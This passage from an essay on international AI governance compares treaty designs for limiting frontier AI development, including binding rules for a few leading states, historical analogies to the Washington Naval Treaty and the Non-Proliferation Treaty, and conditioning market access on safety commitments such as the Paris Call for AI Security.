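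Even the two years between Vienna and Montreal would be a long time in AI. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, training methods would improve ninefold in that time. Finke proposes reversing the order, so that the limits apply from the start and members negotiate later about when to relax them. This would protect people during the talks, but members would have to make the hardest decision when they sign.

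### Binding rules for a few states

An agreement could place strict duties on the countries that host leading developers and ask the rest for pledges. This could be practical for AI because there are so few leading developers. Small groups of rivals have limited their most important weapons before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers accepted numerical limits on the size of warships and their guns, even for ships not yet built. The treaty lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice, but several members had already broken its terms or its spirit.

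Leaving most countries with voluntary pledges works only while they are far behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next might take a couple of years to catch up. The treaty could deal with this by having every member accept the strict rules on joining, with the rules taking effect as soon as a company there plans a training run above the threshold. A country that never reached that point would lose nothing by agreeing.

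Poorer countries may still see this as a way for the leaders to protect their position. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has different rules for states with and without nuclear weapons. It has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Four exceptions in half a century is a good record for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues argue that even one would be too many for superintelligence.

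### Market access for members

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI Security, in which developers promise to disclose known risks and prepare ways to interrupt their models. Non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed, and that Macron wants to make agreement with its principles a condition for access to markets, which would reward membership.

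A condition like this achieves little if the promise behind it is weak. The French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), so a company could sign, keep its customers and change nothing. Robert Trager and colleagues propose a stricter version, described by Scholefield and colleagues, in which an international body would certify that a country enforces common safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

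The evidence for restricting market access is better than for most other designs. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban gave outsiders a reason to join, trade treaties work more consistently than other kinds, and the EU already keeps AI systems that break its rules off its market. Suppose a company earns 30 per cent of its revenue in member countries and the safety rules would cost it 5 per cent. It will comply even if its own government stays outside. But if the rules required it to abandon its best model, at a cost of half its revenue, it would rather lose the 30 per cent. The threat of losing market access can probably get companies to accept testing, reporting and audits, but it is unlikely to get them to accept a halt.

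The threat is also weaker if the members need what they are refusing to buy. If both the United States and China stayed out, the members would lose access to most of the best AI systems, and their own businesses would soon ask for exceptions. If either joined, companies in the other would lose a very large market, and the members would still have advanced systems.
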